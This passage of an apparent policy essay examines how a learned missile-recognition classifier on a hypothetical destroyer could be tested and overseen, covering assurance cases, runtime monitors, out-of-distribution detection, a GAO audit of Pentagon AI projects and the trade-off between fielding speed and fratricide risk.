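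The limits that provide this protection also exclude some threats. A missile diving from high altitude falls outside them, as does a propeller drone flying at 60 metres per second, so the crew must deal with both in some other way. An enemy who learns the limits can also choose to attack from outside them. Commanders will be tempted to widen the limits. If they lowered the minimum speed to 50 metres per second to include drones, a friendly jet landing on a nearby carrier could also fall within the limits, because it would be low, inbound and flying at about 70 metres per second.

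The cap of two launches would stop a faulty system from emptying its launchers, but it would not prevent the first mistake. The Gettysburg fired only two missiles at friendly jets, and the same cap would have allowed both.

### Putting the argument in writing

Developers can set out their reasons for trusting the system in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with one claim and divide it into smaller ones until a test result, an analysis or an order supports each. For the destroyer, the main claim could be that the system, used within its limits, will attack friendly or civilian aircraft no more often than officials have agreed to accept. It depends on at least five others:

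| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system cannot fire at an object outside the limits | Rules | Code review; tests on both sides of each limit | A radar error that makes a high, slow aircraft look low and fast |
| Friendly aircraft stay out of the zone | Crew and commanders | Flight plans, orders, a working data link | A change of plan that does not reach the ship |
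| The classifier rejects friendly aircraft that enter the zone anyway | Data | Recorded and staged low passes by friendly aircraft | Too few passes, or passes unlike those in war |
| A detector refers unfamiliar objects to the crew | Data | Tests with kinds of object missing from the training data | A friendly aircraft that resembles a known missile |
| The crew stops a wrong launch in time | Crew | Exercises with planted errors | No information apart from the classifier's label |

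The argument is thinnest at the third claim. Suppose that 100,000 friendly aircraft pass the ship during trials and the classifier labels 100 of them as missiles, an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Only 50 of the 100,000 meet the speed, height and course limits and enter the zone. If the classifier is as reliable on those 50 as on the rest, the expected number of wrong launch requests is

50 × 0.001 = 0.05

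But these are the friendly aircraft that fly most like missiles. If the classifier mislabels a fifth of them, the number is

50 × 0.2 = 10

Both figures are compatible with the same 100 errors in the trials. The rules and the classifier both use speed and height, so testers cannot treat their errors as independent.

To find out which figure is closer to the truth, testers have to fly friendly jets low and fast towards the ship. They would need 299 independent passes without an error, under the zero-failure rule, to show that the classifier mislabels fewer than 1 per cent of such aircraft.

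The people who write assurance cases usually want the weapon approved, so they may collect support for each claim without looking hard for claims they have left out. The Gettysburg's crew were wrong about which friendly aircraft were still flying, partly because their data link was down, so even the harmless-looking claim that friendly aircraft will stay out of the zone needs checking. Writing the claim out at least gives an independent reviewer something specific to challenge. A reviewer who asked what happens to the zone when the link fails might get the engineers to make the zone expire automatically at that moment.

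### A simple program that can block a launch

The destroyer's rules are an example of a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler component that watches a system in use and restricts or stops it when it crosses set limits. When the classifier requests a launch, the monitor checks the track's speed, height, course and position before passing the request on. The monitor doesn't have to recognise a missile, so it can be a short piece of ordinary code. Reviewers can read all of it, and engineers may be able to prove that it never passes a request outside the limits. Retraining the classifier doesn't change the monitor, so this part of the approval remains valid after an update.

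When the monitor blocks a request, the system needs a fallback. An aircraft's autopilot can often fly straight and level, but a warship under attack has no equally safe option. Holding fire protects the approaching object if it is a friendly jet, but endangers the ship's crew if it is a missile.

The destroyer could fall back on a hand-written classifier whose launches the crew must approve one by one. This would be slower and perhaps less accurate, and evaluators would have to test it as thoroughly as the learned version, including the handover. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 57 seconds to travel from the edge of the zone to a point 3 kilometres from the ship. At 800 metres per second it takes 21 seconds. If the handover comes halfway through the faster missile's flight, the crew has about ten seconds to understand what has happened and decide.

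The monitor can also be wrong if its measurements are wrong. If radar interference produces a false track moving at 300 metres per second, 20 metres above the sea, the monitor will allow the launch. The interceptor's own seeker may then find a real aircraft, as Hawley says happened with the F/A-18 in 2003. Connecting the monitor to a second kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera, would help because interference between radars does not affect a camera, whereas adding another program that reads the same radar data would not help.

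### Objects unlike the training data

An ordinary classifier has to give every input one of the labels it knows. Engineers can add a detector that checks whether the input resembles the training data and refers it to the crew if it doesn't. The classifier's score can be a poor guide to whether an object is unfamiliar, since the tank recogniser in the dusty town gave a score of 0.9 to vehicles that were nearly all lorries. A common alternative is to measure how far the input lies from the training examples.

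Suppose the missiles in the training data flew at an average of 290 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 20, and at an average height of 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 10. The distance of a new track from these missiles is

*D* = √( ((speed − 290)/20)² + ((height − 20)/10)² )

If both measurements follow a bell curve and vary independently, about 95 per cent of such missiles have a *D* below 2.45, so the engineers refer anything above that to the crew:

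| Track | Speed (m/s) | Height (m) | *D* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known missile | 300 | 15 | 0.7 | Familiar |
| New enemy missile | 350 | 50 | 4.2 | Referred to the crew |
| Friendly jet on a very low pass | 280 | 30 | 1.1 | Familiar |

The detector has referred the missile, which the ship should shoot down, and accepted the jet, which the ship should not shoot down. The arithmetic is correct, but the detector measures whether an object is unusual, not whether the classifier is about to misclassify it. A real detector would compare hundreds of values from inside the network, including details of the radar echo, and might well separate the jet from the missiles. But it would still accept any friendly object that the network represents in much the same way as a missile.

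Referrals also have a cost. With this threshold, the detector refers 5 per cent of missiles of the familiar kind. In an attack by ten of them, the chance that the crew has to deal with at least one referral is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Error rates for these detectors come mostly from experiments on everyday photographs. In those experiments, detectors generally do well when new pictures are very different from the training pictures, and much worse when they show a new category that resembles a known one. Friendly jets that fly like missiles are an example of the harder case. To get an error rate relevant to the destroyer, testers would have to leave whole kinds of aircraft and missile out of the training data and count how many of them the detector referred. Even then, the result would apply only to objects about as unusual as the ones left out.

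### Checking the system at sea

The Navy could gather much of the missing evidence before it lets the classifier fire. It could run the classifier on ships already at sea, without connecting it to the launchers, and record every launch the system would have requested. If ten ships each met 50 friendly aircraft that satisfied the limits, and the classifier labelled none of the 500 a missile, its error rate for such aircraft would probably be below 0.6 per cent. (Aircraft from the same squadron tend to fly in similar ways, so the 500 would be equivalent to somewhat fewer independent trials.) However, crews meet few enemy missiles and little jamming in peacetime, so this method would provide little evidence of how the classifier handles either.

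After the launchers are connected, engineers can keep comparing the ship's radar data with the test data. Suppose the detector referred 5 per cent of tracks during testing, but refers 12 of the first 100 after the destroyer moves to another sea. If the underlying rate were still 5 per cent, the chance of 12 or more referrals would be only about 0.4 per cent. Someone should then find out what has changed, and they can do this before the system attacks anything by mistake.

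But this check detects changes in the data, not errors, so a new allied drone that looks just like a missile would raise no alarm. It may also be impossible to confirm what the ship has shot down, because the wreckage sinks. For very rare mistakes, the first clear sign may be an attack on a friendly aircraft.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, gives a real example of a model failing in unfamiliar conditions. Maven's image recognition was initially trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When American staff tried to use it to track refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they found that it was not useful there, and the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI uses this case to argue that operators cannot spot such failures in real time, but here people did notice. The failure was probably obvious,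 and nobody had to decide within seconds whether to fire.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Department of Defense's operational test manual for AI includes several of these measures. It covers missile defence as well as ordinary purchases, so a learned classifier aboard an Aegis ship would need this testing even if the ship's defensive role exempted it from senior review.

Test plans must include a "model card", a short document on the model's abilities, performance and limits, and a "data card" on the origin and handling of the data. For the destroyer, the model card might record that testers tried the classifier against four types of missile in open water but never in heavy rain, and that it is unsuitable against drones. Programme managers must decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must ensure that users notice changes in the data in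 time. They must also support systems that raise an alarm, disengage the weapon, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including after it has left its expected envelope, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. A tester could show the destroyer's officers a recorded track, ask them how the classifier will label it, and then run the classifier. Officers who often guess wrong are poorly placed to supervise the system.

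All this is close to what a good assurance case would need. However, neither the manual nor the directive sets an error rate that a weapon must meet, and the director of the test office can approve exceptions for the programmes the office oversees. The department's developmental test office says the methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging". Besides its guidebook on AI, the department completed a guidebook on testing autonomous systems in September 2025. GAO points out that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally not binding, so programmes can choose whether to follow such documents.

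### A certificate before the contract

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress put some of this into law. AI systems would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon could award a contract. The developer would also have to supply a model card listing known gaps in the training data, conditions likely to reduce performance, failures testers found, and uses for which the system is not certified.

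The department's manual already requires model cards, so ARI would mainly add the force of law and an earlier deadline. The earlier deadline would help because, before a unit depends on the weapon, the buyer can more easily reject a company that will not disclose its training data. But the final model often won't exist before the award, because the developer will train it under the contract and on military data. In those cases, the first card would describe a prototype. Congress could solve this by requiring one card for the prototype before the award, another for the finished model before fielding, and a new one after every retraining.

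ARI's other proposal is less convincing. It would give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It bases this partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. That study may not apply to the officer on the destroyer, who would see a symbol and a few numbers instead of a direct view like a driver's.

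The rule might not have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew may have had more than five seconds even by the shorter estimate. ARI itself says that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, which makes five seconds an odd minimum. The exemption would probably cover Patriot, Aegis and the imagined destroyer. The rule would matter more for drones that search for targets on land, where a five-second pause would rarely do harm and a longer one would often be acceptable.

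### Ten projects under audit

The best public evidence of what programmes actually do comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026. The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". In 2021 it set out six tenets, including oversight, testing and monitoring, and in 2022 it listed 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all were weapons.

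EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |

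The answers on monitoring are the most worrying, because monitoring after approval is one of the main arguments for approving a learned system on incomplete tests. A programme should not get credit for monitoring if it is unclear whether the monitoring will happen. The answers on risk are easier to misread, because a good review is supposed to find risks. The six projects that found some may be in better shape than the four that found none.

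The projects have some excuses. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of them were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. A project can also test its software well without mentioning the tenets in its requirements. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO carried out the survey between June and August 2025, so most of it is more than a year old.

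Some of the obstacles were practical. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous site's summary of the audit, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. The test manual refers testers to the Responsible AI toolkit for details and tells them to seek access to training data and trained models through the contract. If these problems are common, testers of secret weapons may be unable to follow the manual even if they want to.

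The office that is supposed to help them had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts were unfinished in April, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they had during that period. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing, but according to NPR it had done neither by 22 October.

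Unfinished efforts do not prove that any weapon is unsafe, and some of the 64 efforts concern matters such as training and recruitment. The meaning of "Responsible AI" is also changing. Under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, it should use models free of company restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. A programme could meet that standard without measuring how often its classifier mistakes a jet for a missile.

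### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because members of both parties thought the armed services were letting their own programmes avoid rigorous testing. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) describes the office's first defining case, an automated air defence gun called the Sergeant York. The gun failed badly in live tests. The test office, rather than the service that wanted the gun, judged it ineffective, and the Pentagon cancelled it shortly afterwards.

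In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the office's staff, partly to save money. A summary of the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) puts the expected savings at more than $300 million a year. Removing duplicate reviews may well be sensible, since each service has its own testers. But the destroyer's assurance case needs someone outside the programme to look for flaws in it, and learned components add to that work because new versions of them have to be examined. The Pentagon is therefore reducing the number of independent reviewers when it will probably need more.

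### The case for speed

The Pentagon's leaders think fielding weapons too late is the greater danger. President Trump's June memorandum is meant to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and in September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will focus on developing drones and other autonomous weapons. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he said that the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

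Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose 20 missiles attack the destroyer's group. If the crews stop 80 per cent with the old software and would stop 95 per cent with the learned classifier, four missiles get through instead of one. An opponent willing to accept more accidents can also put new software into service sooner and learn from using it. ARI wants tighter rules but accepts that autonomy has military advantages. The strongest is that a drone can continue its mission after the enemy has jammed its radio link, when a drone that needs a person's approval would be useless.

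Officials have to weigh the three extra hits against the chance of an attack during the delay and the number of friendly aircraft the new classifier would endanger. For the destroyer, that number could be 0.05 or 10 given the same test results. A few weeks of low passes by friendly jets might show which figure is closer. Skipping the passes would save those weeks, but officials would then approve the weapon without knowing whether it will shoot down their own pilots.

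Testing is also probably not the main reason weapons arrive late. In its December 2025 report on weapons testing, GAO says that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 in 2019, even though the Pentagon had rewritten its purchasing rules in the meantime to speed up delivery. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO thinks tests mostly reveal that the original plans were unrealistic. Officials at the Air Force's test centre also told GAO that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers lost time they could have spent fixing faults.

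GAO wants testers to join programmes earlier, test in repeated rounds and get regular user feedback. These practices appeared mainly in the rules for buying software and urgently needed equipment, and much less in those governing most weapons spending. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. As of March 2026, it planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year. Earlier testing would suit learned components because developers can still collect missing data cheaply at that stage.

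Officials could get some of the benefit of speed by approving the destroyer's classifier early for a narrow use. They might allow captains to switch it on only in the open ocean, under attack, and with no friendly aircraft within 50 kilometres. Meanwhile, other ships could run it in busier waters with the launchers disconnected and record how it behaves. Officials should write the conditions for any wider use into the first approval, since ARI is probably right that restrictions become harder to impose once units depend on a weapon and its programme has supporters.
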